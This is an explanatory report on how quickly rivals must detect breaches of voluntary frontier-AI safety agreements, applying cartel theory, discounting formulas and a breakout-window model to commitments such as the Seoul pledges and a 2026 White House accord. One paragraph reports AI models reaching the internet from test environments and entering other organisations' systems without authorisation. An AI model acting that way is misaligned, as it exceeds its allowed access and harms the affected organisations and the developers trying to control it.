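# How quickly defection from voluntary AI safety agreements must be detected

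## Voluntary AI safety agreements and what counts as defection

In a voluntary AI safety agreement, companies that build advanced AI models publicly promise to take certain precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. These promises are not legally binding. Companies have made them since 2023, some alone and some jointly at the invitation of governments. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They focus on the harms people fear most from these models: help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and models that act outside their developers' control.

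A company that breaks a voluntary AI safety agreement faces no penalty under the agreement itself. It may still keep its word because of how others would react, especially rival companies that made the same promise and could stop keeping it. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond to a breach. Rivals can respond only to a breach they know about, so whether an agreement is self-enforcing depends heavily on how soon they find out.

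### The promises in force

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first prominent set of voluntary AI safety commitments, made by seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought them notable for their explicit focus on frontier models.

The broadest agreement still in force is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed it in May 2024 at an AI safety summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul, and others joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from several continents, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

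According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the companies said they would assess a model's risks before and during training and again when deploying it. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk "would be deemed intolerable", and they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep it below its threshold. They also promised red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm, to find its weak points) and public reports on what their models can and cannot do.

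The signatories have leeway, though. They noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future", and they may withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Since the companies set the thresholds, two signatories can keep the same promise in quite different ways.

Each company sets out the details in its own safety framework, a published protocol for evaluating models for severe risks and for applying security measures and safeguards in response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, traces the practice to September 2023. METR counted sixteen companies that promised a framework at Seoul, four that joined afterwards and twelve that had published one by the time of its count. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, and some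 frameworks include clauses on what the company will do if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

The newest promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the press has used both names. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

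The accord has four steps, which it calls layers, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording of each:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. (Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.) The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
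2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes whatever they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems in them.

The agreement does not limit how fast a company may develop its models. In the weeks before the signing, several executives had called for pacing, which means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match, but they signed only a promise about checks. Companies are tempted to break it because the checks take time and money, and because of what they might uncover.

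National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no certification. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor or how the auditor should test, and no duty to publish the result. The company may well pick and pay the auditor itself. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, although Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. The signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

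The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and it commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. On 3 December, task force members met the companies and set some deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance. This order is a little odd, because an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed minimum to audit against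 for the first month. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

A separate and vaguer arrangement covers testing by the US government. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to hand over their most powerful models for tests up to 30 days before public release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In August the White House said it had finished the framework for these tests but would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Companies that have not seen the framework cannot tell whether a rival is breaking it.

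### Why a company might break its word

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back a new model until they finish a set of safety tests. The tests cost money and, worse, take weeks in which a competitor may pull ahead. Each developer can comply, or defect by secretly skipping the tests. This is a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs are ordered as in the table, which uses invented numbers and lists A's payoff first in each cell.

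| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| A defects | T, S (5, 0) | R, R (1, 1) |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to comply with a voluntary safety agreement or defect from it. A developer that defects undetected while the other complies gets T (here 5), and the complying developer gets S (0). Each gets C (3) if both comply and R (1) if both defect and race, so T > C > R > S. A does better by defecting if B complies (5 against 3) and also if B defects (1 against 0). The same is true for B. Two developers that meet only once and care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Textbooks usually add the condition that 2C is greater than T + S (here 6 against 5), so that the two cannot do better than mutual compliance by taking turns to defect.

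Repetition can change this. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the two developers face the same choice every month, with no known final month. A defector gains T − C, here 2, for each month its rival keeps complying. Once the rival finds out and stops complying, both race, and the defector gets R instead of C, a loss of 2 a month for as long as the breakdown lasts. If the rival reacts after one month, the defector gains only 2 before these losses begin, so defecting is a bad choice for any company that cares about the next year. If the rival takes two years to react, the defector gains 48 first, and a company that gives later gains less weight than early ones may think defecting is worthwhile.

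The rival's plan in this example, to comply until it observes a breach and then withdraw its cooperation, is a trigger strategy. It deters nobody if the breach stays hidden. It also fails if both sides know when the game will end. In the last month neither side has to fear retaliation, so both defect. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. This problem is relevant to AI developers because one of them might expect to win a lead so large that no later round matters.

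In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said they would favour slowing down if their rivals did so too. That is consistent with the table, where both sides prefer 3 each to 1 each. It is equally consistent with a game in which C is higher than T, so that a developer has no wish to cheat a rival that keeps its word, and monitoring serves mainly to reassure each developer that the other is complying. Public statements cannot establish which game developers actually face, since a developer that would cheat has good reason to say the same thing. The prisoner's dilemma is the more cautious assumption for working out how fast detection has to be, because monitoring quick enough to deter a developer that is tempted to cheat will generally be quick enough for one that is not.

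### Defection, accident and revision

Defection means breaking a safety promise that is still in force, whether secretly or openly. It involves taking a shortcut in training, deployment or disclosure.

A developer takes a shortcut in training if, for example, its own tests show that a half-trained model exceeds the danger threshold in its framework and it continues training with no safeguard in place. It takes a shortcut in deployment if it puts a model to use before finishing the tests it promised. That includes internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, which outsiders have little chance of noticing. It takes a shortcut in disclosure if, for example, it leaves a failed test out of the model card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

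In real cases, it is often unclear whether a company has defected. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the agreed access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated that report. If the promise covered every new model from the day of the summit, then any release since then without such testing was a breach. If the companies had only agreed to work out terms of access, they were slow but had not broken the agreement. Both readings are possible, so a rival that treated the delay as defection would have been acting on its own interpretation.

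The 2026 accord leaves room for the same kind of dispute, and vague rules are themselves a source of error. The accord has no test of independence, so a signatory can hire a firm it has worked with for years as its "independent" auditor and still claim to have complied. Such a dispute may stem from bad faith, poor drafting, or both, and nobody can establish a breach until the parties agree on what the rule requires.

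A signatory that breaches the accord by mistake has not defected. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's language on hacking to these cases and to similar disclosures by Meta and OpenAI. If the same thing happened to a signatory today, it would violate the plain wording of the accord, but it would be a serious failure of control rather than a defection, because nobody at the company had decided to break the accord. It would become a defection if the company found the fault and chose to conceal it or carry on regardless. The signatories promised to resolve such problems promptly but set no deadline, so there is no fixed point at which slow repair becomes a broken promise.

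A company may also publicly replace its framework with a weaker one. If it follows the new version from that day on, it has left the old promise rather than broken it. This can be just as bad for safety and may well set off the same race, but rivals learn of the change that day and have nothing to detect. Following the weaker rule before announcing it does count as defection. A quiet edit to a web page falls somewhere in between, because the change is public in principle but rivals still need someone to notice it.

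### What "detected" means

Several steps separate a breach from its consequences, and people often mean different ones by "detection." The table follows a hypothetical case through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Date | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | A developer continues a training run without the tests it promised | 1 March | 0 |
| First trace | An engineer objects in an internal message | 20 March | 19 |
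| Confirmation | The external auditor establishes that the tests did not take place | 10 May | 70 |
| Attribution | Rivals learn which company skipped the tests, and that managers decided to do so | 1 June | 92 |
| Response | The rivals' countermeasures take effect | 15 July | 136 |

Someone who runs a reporting line for employees could fairly say this breach was detected in 19 days, while the auditor would say 70. The rivals took 92 days, because until then they either knew nothing or could not tell whether the breach was deliberate or accidental. With the payoffs used above, the defector would have earned a little over 1 if the breach had ended after 19 days, and about 6 if it had ended after 92. But the defector keeps gaining until the response takes effect, by which time it has earned about 9. A claim that a monitoring scheme "detects breaches within three weeks" therefore means little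 unless readers know which stage of detection it refers to.

Deterrence depends on when a rival can act, so the detection delay, D, is the time from the start of a shortcut until a rival has enough evidence to act on, which is 92 days in the example. The response delay, ℓ, is the time from that point until the rival's response takes effect, another 44 days. D normally ends with attribution, although a rival that tolerates risk or has little to lose might act on weaker evidence.

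A long time can pass between the first trace of a defection and its attribution. On the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball's summary of the report, the emails also indicated that executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Whether or not any of this broke a promise, the evidence was in OpenAI's emails for months before anyone at a rival could read it.

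The accord would not necessarily have closed that gap. Its internal teams and external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies have not promised to publish the reports or show them to one another. An auditor could confirm a breach within days and the board could discuss it the same week, but D would continue until the other signatories found out. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, might confirm a breach sooner, but they shorten D only if they are free to tell the other signatories what they find.

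## How much detection delay repeated play can tolerate

Most of the theory of how quickly companies must detect cheating on an agreement comes from economists who study cartels. Companies that fix prices have much the same problem as companies that promise to be careful with AI. Courts won't enforce price-fixing agreements, which are usually illegal, so the companies have to catch cheats themselves.

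Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) made detection central to the study of oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers. A cartel member that secretly cuts its prices earns more than it would by keeping to the agreement, until the others learn of the cut and match it. If they learn of cuts slowly or miss some, the cartel has to either settle for prices not far above the competitive level, where cheating brings in little, or limit itself to the parts of the market it can police. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) describes the theory as still central to merger policy in most of the world.

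Stigler asked how much business a cheat could win before its rivals grew suspicious, not how long it could cheat. To set a time limit, we also need a theory of what companies do once they detect cheating. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, treated an oligopoly as a "supergame", an endless series of ordinary games between the same players. The simplest trigger strategy, in which everyone returns to ordinary competition for good after the first breach, comes from this work. Friedman thought the usual idea of a "threat" made no sense in such games and wrote of "temptation" instead. In the AI case, developers don't need to threaten a special punishment, because racing is already their best response to a rival that races.

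Friedman also accounted for discounting, the lower weight people give to later gains. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that most early work on these games left it out. Without discounting, any finite detection delay would be tolerable, because an endless punishment outweighs any temporary gain.

### A fixed delay

Suppose that a breach always takes the same time to come to light (D) and the response always takes the same further time to have effect (ℓ). At a discount rate r, a gain of 1 that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−rt) today. A developer that complies for ever earns C a year, which is worth C/r in total. A defector earns T a year until the response takes effect and R a year from then on, which is worth

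[T − (T − R)e^(−r(D + ℓ))] / r.

Compliance pays if C/r is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by r and rearranging gives

e^(−r(D + ℓ)) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R),

and taking logarithms gives the limit on the total delay:

**D + ℓ ≤ (1/r) ln[(T − R)/(T − C)]**

Here T − C is the yearly gain from defecting, and T − R is the yearly drop in income once rivals respond. A larger gain shortens the tolerable delay, and a larger drop lengthens it. Cutting a month from detection has the same effect as cutting a month from response.

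If T = 3, C = 2, R = 1 and the discount rate is 10% a year, the fraction in the brackets is 2 and the limit is 6.9 years. At exactly that delay, the defector gains 1 a year for 6.9 years and then loses 1 a year forever. The gain and the loss are each worth 5 today. The payoffs in the earlier table (5, 3 and 1) give the same limit because the yearly gain and loss are again equal.

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the equivalent condition for companies that act in separate periods, such as months or quarters. They find that the longer rivals take to learn of a price cut, the more patient a company must be to keep to a cartel. Infrequent dealings have the same effect as slow detection, since a rival that knows of the breach still has to wait for its next chance to respond. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The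 Economics of Tacit Collusion*, give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Holding fewer, larger auctions gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting the others and delayed any retaliation.

### Detection at random

The delay before a breach is discovered is rarely predictable, because an employee may talk in the first week or never. In the simplest model, a continuing breach has the same chance of discovery every month, however long it has lasted. The monitoring intensity m is the expected number of discoveries per month, so the mean delay is 1/m months.

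Suppose that rivals respond at once. In a short spell of length dt, a defector gains (T − C)dt by carrying on. It also runs a risk of m dt that someone finds the breach, which would cost it C − R per month from then on, a loss worth (C − R)/r. Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

m(C − R)/r ≥ T − C, or **m ≥ r(T − C)/(C − R)**

Both rates must be in the same unit of time. With the payoffs above and a discount rate of 10% a year, m must be at least 0.1 a year, or about 0.008 a month, so the longest tolerable mean delay is 10 years, compared with 6.9 years for a fixed delay.

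The random delay is easier to tolerate because it gives the defector no guaranteed period of profit. Some breaches come out early, when the defector has gained little and has a long and valuable future to lose. This strengthens deterrence more than very late detection of other breaches weakens it, since losses in the distant future hardly count. A fixed delay of 10 years would reduce the weight of the punishment to 37% of its immediate value. With a random delay averaging 10 years, the expected weight is 50%, which is just enough to deter defection here.

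The gap between the two limits grows as cooperation becomes more valuable. If the yearly loss from ending cooperation is ten times the yearly gain from defecting, a fixed delay can last up to 2.4/r, and a random delay can average up to 10/r.

Stigler's arithmetic shows how m depends on the number of people who might reveal a breach. If each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 such customers and almost 100% with 1,000. He concluded that cartels would hold when selling to small buyers and fail when selling to a few big ones. By the same reasoning, a shortcut that shows in a model with millions of users should come out much sooner than one that only a handful of engineers know about, although colleagues who share a secret act less independently than Stigler's customers.

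### When the contest may end soon

A limit of 6.9 years suggests that monitoring is easy, but it depends on the developers expecting to compete on the same terms forever. Suppose instead that the contest may end at any moment, at a rate of 1 a year, and that payoffs then stop for both developers, perhaps because a new technology displaces them. The contest then lasts a year on average, and the chance that it is still going after t years is e^(−t). A gain due at that time is worth e^(−0.1t) × e^(−t), or e^(−1.1t), so the effective discount rate is 1.1 a year. The fixed limit falls from 6.9 years to 7.6 months.

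The table uses the same payoffs throughout and an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year.

| Average time until the contest ends | Longest fixed delay | Longest mean random delay |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 years | 19 months | 28 months |
| 18 months | 10.8 months | 15.7 months |
| 1 year | 7.6 months | 10.9 months |
| 6 months | 4.0 months | 5.7 months |

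The limit depends far more on how soon the contest is expected to end than on how much a company discounts the future. In the one-year row, the fixed limit would be 8.3 months for a company that did not discount at all and 6.9 months for one with twice the usual discount rate. Halving the expected length of the contest cuts the limit to 4.0 months.

Ivaldi and colleagues get the same effect for a market in which an outside innovator may wipe out the existing companies. If there are two companies and the chance of this happening in each period is more than a half, they cannot sustain collusion, however patient they are. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that competition authorities need to worry less about collusion in innovative markets. This is bad news for voluntary AI safety agreements, which are hard to sustain under the same conditions as cartels.

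Nobody knows which row applies to AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted that very rapid progress could make the developers' situation more like a game played only once. But they called the case for a definite finish line speculative and thought AI might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a scenario, meant as an illustration rather than an estimate, in which AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the contest lasted 18 months on average and could end at any time, the fixed limit would be about 11 months.

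Growth, by contrast, lengthens the tolerable delay. Ivaldi and colleagues find that collusion is easier in a growing market, provided no new companies enter, because today's gains from cheating are small compared with tomorrow's profits. If all payoffs grew at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the effective discount rate in the one-year case would fall from 1.1 to 0.6, and the limit would rise to about 14 months. But fast growth also attracts new competitors, which may never have made the promise.

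The difference between fixed and random delays affects how auditors should plan their visits. Suppose auditors come once a year on a known date and catch every breach in progress. A developer that chooses when to defect will start the day after they leave and have a full year before it is caught, well over the 7.6 months it takes to make defection worthwhile. The average delay would be six months only if breaches began on random days. Surprise visits that average two a year and are equally likely at any time give a mean delay of six months whenever the breach begins, which is enough to deter defection if the response is immediate.

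If the response takes 44 days to have effect, as in the hypothetical case in the previous section, the longest tolerable mean delay in detection falls from 10.9 months to 8.2. This limit falls by more than 44 days because the delay in response is certain, whereas detection may come early.

### More companies

So far there have been only two developers. Suppose that n companies share a market equally, that a defector takes the whole market until the others respond, and that nobody makes a profit afterwards. If the whole market is worth 1, then T = 1, C = 1/n and R = 0, and the limit becomes

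**D + ℓ ≤ (1/r) ln[n/(n − 1)]**

At the effective rate of 1.1 a year, the longest tolerable delay is 7.6 months for two companies, 4.4 months for three and 2.0 months for six, the number that signed the White House accord. For the twenty companies that METR counted as having made the Seoul commitments, it is 17 days. The limit falls as the number of companies rises because each has a smaller share to lose and a larger share to take from the others. Ivaldi and colleagues express the same result as a minimum discount factor, the weight a company must give to the next period's profit relative to this period's. The minimum is 1/2 with two companies and 2/3 with three.

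The agreement can tolerate only as much delay as the member with the shortest limit allows. If the companies differ only in share, that member is the smallest company. A company with a share s has a limit of (1/r) ln[1/(1 − s)], which is 35 days for a share of 10%. A strong company can also be hard to hold to an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a company with lower costs has less to fear from a price war because it would still make money in one. A leading AI developer may likewise expect to do well in an open race. If its R were 1.5 instead of 1 in the main example, its limit would fall from 7.6 months to 4.4.

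The figures for six and twenty companies are probably too strict for AI. They come from markets in which every customer switches to a slightly cheaper version of an identical product. A developer that skips a month of tests does not win all its rivals' customers. If extra companies left T, C and R unchanged, they would not affect the limit.

More companies also means more potential observers, but this helps only if they share what they see. In Stigler's model, a cheat can take a little business from each rival without arousing suspicion, so its total gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. In his example with ten sellers and 100 buyers, a cheat could raise its sales undetected by about 5% at the expense of any one rival, or about 50% at the expense of all nine. If the nine pooled their information, that total would fall to about 29%. The White House accord does not set up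 such a pool, and Stigler warned that the cheat might be a member of the pool and supply false information.

### Short punishments and known end dates

In the basic formula the punishment never ends. Real companies would probably want to restore an agreement that had served them well, and Askell and colleagues point out that a degree of forgiveness can stop an error or misunderstanding from turning into lasting distrust. Forgiveness also makes defection cheaper. If both sides race for a time P after a breach and then return to compliance, the limit becomes

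D + ℓ ≤ (1/r) ln[1 + ((C − R)/(T − C))(1 − e^(−rP))].

The table shows this limit for the main example, at the effective rate of 1.1 a year.

| Length of the punishment | Longest fixed delay |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months |
| 3 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1 year | 5.6 months |
| For ever | 7.6 months |

If a developer gains as much per week from a breach as it loses per week under punishment, the punishment must last longer than the breach to deter it, because the punishment comes later and the contest may end before it is complete. Two developers that plan to forgive after three months of punishment therefore need to detect and answer a breach within about ten weeks. They can choose a longer punishment or pay for faster detection.

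A harsher punishment would give them more time. If retaliation could permanently cut the defector's payoff to 0 instead of 1, the limit would rise to 12 months. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one targeted company. But they add that retaliation deters only if those retaliating would have good reason to carry it out. They would clearly have good reason to return to racing, but perhaps not to mount a costly campaign against one company.

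Developers can also tolerate a longer detection delay if they promise less. Overgaard and Møllgaard find that companies can sometimes sustain partial collusion when they can't sustain perfect collusion, much as Stigler expected cartels with poor detection to settle for lower prices. Suppose a shorter list of tests brings half the benefit of the full list but cuts the temptation to a fifth, so that C − R is 0.5 and T − C is 0.2. The longest tolerable delay then rises from 7.6 months to about 14. This may help explain why voluntary promises tend to be modest, although companies also have simpler reasons not to promise much.

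A known final date undermines even a permanent punishment. As the previous section described, cooperation unravels backwards from the last month, and detection delay sets the size of each step. Suppose that an agreement expires after 24 months and that a breach takes six months to detect and answer. A breach that begins in month 18 or later cannot be punished before the agreement expires, so both developers defect from month 18. A breach that begins in month 12 would be punished only from month 18, when cooperation would have collapsed anyway, so both defect from month 12. The same reasoning moves the collapse back to month 6 and then to the first day. Faster detection makes the steps smaller but does not stop the unravelling.

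A contest that might end at any time does not unravel in this way, because a breach always puts future gains at risk. A fixed expiry date is therefore risky for a voluntary agreement. A law that takes over on a known date could have the same effect, because if everyone must comply from then on regardless of what they did before, rivals can no longer punish a late breach by racing. A law that also penalised earlier breaches would avoid the problem.

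### What the formulas leave out

A delay within the limit makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it, because both developers will race if each expects the other to, however good the monitoring is. The limit also assumes that each developer is certain its rival will comply until the rival detects a breach. Askell and colleagues list trust and low exposure to a partner that does not reciprocate among the factors that favour cooperation. Exposure depends on S, the payoff from complying while the rival defects, which the basic formula omits.

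Suppose that S is 0, and that the rival either follows a trigger strategy or defects secretly from the first day. At the effective rate of 1.1, a total delay of one month makes compliance worthwhile for a developer that thinks its rival is at least 10% likely to be honest. The required probability rises to 32% at three months, 73% at six months and 100% at 7.6 months. Keeping the delay well below the 7.6-month limit is therefore worthwhile, because it lets companies that barely trust each other cooperate. Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* provides some experimental support for this. It reports evidence that a cartel's stability depends on how far patience exceeds the required minimum, whereas standard theory predicts no such effect.

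The formulas also assume that a defector falls back to R, the ordinary racing payoff, as soon as its rivals respond. But an AI developer would keep any progress it had made in secret, and a large enough lead could decide the contest before any response took effect, so the true limit on detection delay may be much shorter. Evidence of defection can also be wrong, and under a permanent trigger strategy one mistaken accusation would start a race that never ends. However, a disaster caused by a reckless developer would harm everyone, including that developer. That risk lowers both T and R, so a developer that took it seriously would keep its promise even with somewhat slower detection.

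## Detection before a head start becomes decisive

A developer that secretly trains a better model still has the model after its rivals find out. If they find out early, they can resume their own work and still compete, but later on the defector may be too far ahead for them to catch up. It then keeps the payoff T permanently instead of falling back to R.

A breakout is a secret advance meant to gain a decisive lead before rivals can respond. The response window, w, is the time after a breakout begins during which rivals can still respond effectively if it is detected. Retaliation can deter a breakout only if inspectors can detect it within this window. Discussions of verification can overlook this condition. For example, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study how to catch tampering with AI chips that report on their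 own use, and assume that retaliation can deter any attack that inspectors can detect.

In May 1989, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a US government group assessed how to verify it. Gan recounts that the group treated collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and preparing countermeasures in time as separate tasks. AI developers could divide the work in the same way. They can tolerate learning late that a rival skipped one routine test, but not that it spent six months secretly training a far stronger model.

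### A single chance to catch a breakout

Gan uses a game to work out how much monitoring it takes to deter a breakout when two rival countries have agreed to pause frontier AI. The game covers one round of decisions, at a public review date. The leader, which has the more capable AI, proposes a monitoring intensity, m. If the follower refuses, both race and each gets a payoff of R. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance.

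If only one country advances and a finding arrives within the window, the other can restart its programme, and both get R. If no finding arrives in time, the country that advanced gets T and the one that waited gets S. These payoffs are totals for the whole contest, unlike the yearly payoffs in the previous section, and there is no later round in which to punish a successful breakout.

Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within w months is e^(−mw), and the chance of being caught in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that breaks out can therefore expect

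e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Compliance pays if this is no more than C. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

**m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]**

The symbol ξ (xi) represents how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. If the window halves, the parties need twice as many findings per month.

In Gan's worked case, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy everything of value and becomes more likely as more countries advance.

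| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | C = 2.5 |
| It breaks out while the other waits | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | T = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | R = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | S = 0.6 |

With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319 findings a month, which means a mean detection delay of at most about 31 months. Monitoring this slow can still deter defection, even though the average finding would come long after the window had closed, because there is a 32% chance of a finding within the 12 months. A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than compliance, and being caught lowers the payoff by 2.2, so a 32% risk is just enough to cancel the gain.

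The random timing of findings is essential here. If detection always took 13 months, every breakout would succeed and nobody would be deterred, whereas if it always took 11 months and the response were immediate, every breakout would fail.

Deterrence also requires that the other country would restart after a finding of defection. In the worked case, restarting recovers half of the strategic control. That half is worth 2, and the chance of surviving is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. Extra development reduces the gain by 0.6, and the greater risk of catastrophe lowers the value of survival by 0.2. Restarting is therefore better than waiting by 0.4, the difference between R and S, so the threat to restart is credible.

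### What the parties will pay for

More monitoring always deters defection better, but it also reduces each country's payoff. Gan sets this reduction at 27 times m, where m is the monitoring rate in findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing (C − R), so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if monitoring at or below this rate is enough to deter defection.

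The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the agreement, so they would rather race.

Any delay in responding shortens the window for useful detection. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader needs two months to restart, detection helps only in the first ten months. The critical window is still 6.89 months, so with a two-month restart the follower's catch-up time must be at least 8.89 months.

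### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader already has. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops while the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less to learn from the leader, until it has only its own slower research to rely on, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

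Both countries keep adding compute (chips, data centres and electricity) during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. After a year in which both sides comply, the gap between them is the same as on the first day. But a follower that broke out then would do its own research twice as fast as on the first day and catch up in 8.6 months.

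The table shows how this affects the agreement. The last column is the value of cooperation after paying for the least monitoring that deters defection. For comparison, racing has a value of 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least m that deters | Longest mean detection delay (months) | Value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 |
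| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 |

From month 18.9 on, the window is shorter than the critical 6.89 months, and the countries have no reason to renew the agreement. Gan's test is meant for proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

A detection deadline that works at the start of a pause can be too long later on. Suppose the countries require detection within a year, and the follower breaks out of the pause at month 12. Inspectors who discover the breakout ten months later have met the deadline, but by then the follower has been ahead of the leader for about six weeks.

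Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months, moving its end from month 18.9 to month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. After month 31.8, a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled end of Gan's 36-month pause, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

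If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the end date would be month 10.9. In this model, an agreement that also stopped compute growth would keep the window from shrinking, but Gan takes that growth as given. Gan does consider adding a commitment by both countries to the same safety research, which they would verify. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and moves the end date to month 25.5.

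### Closely matched rivals

The follower in the main example is weak, with its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Leading AI companies are much more evenly matched, which shortens the window for detecting defection.

Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. This follower catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. Deterrence then takes 0.086 findings a month, which requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example and more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and an agreement could at least begin.

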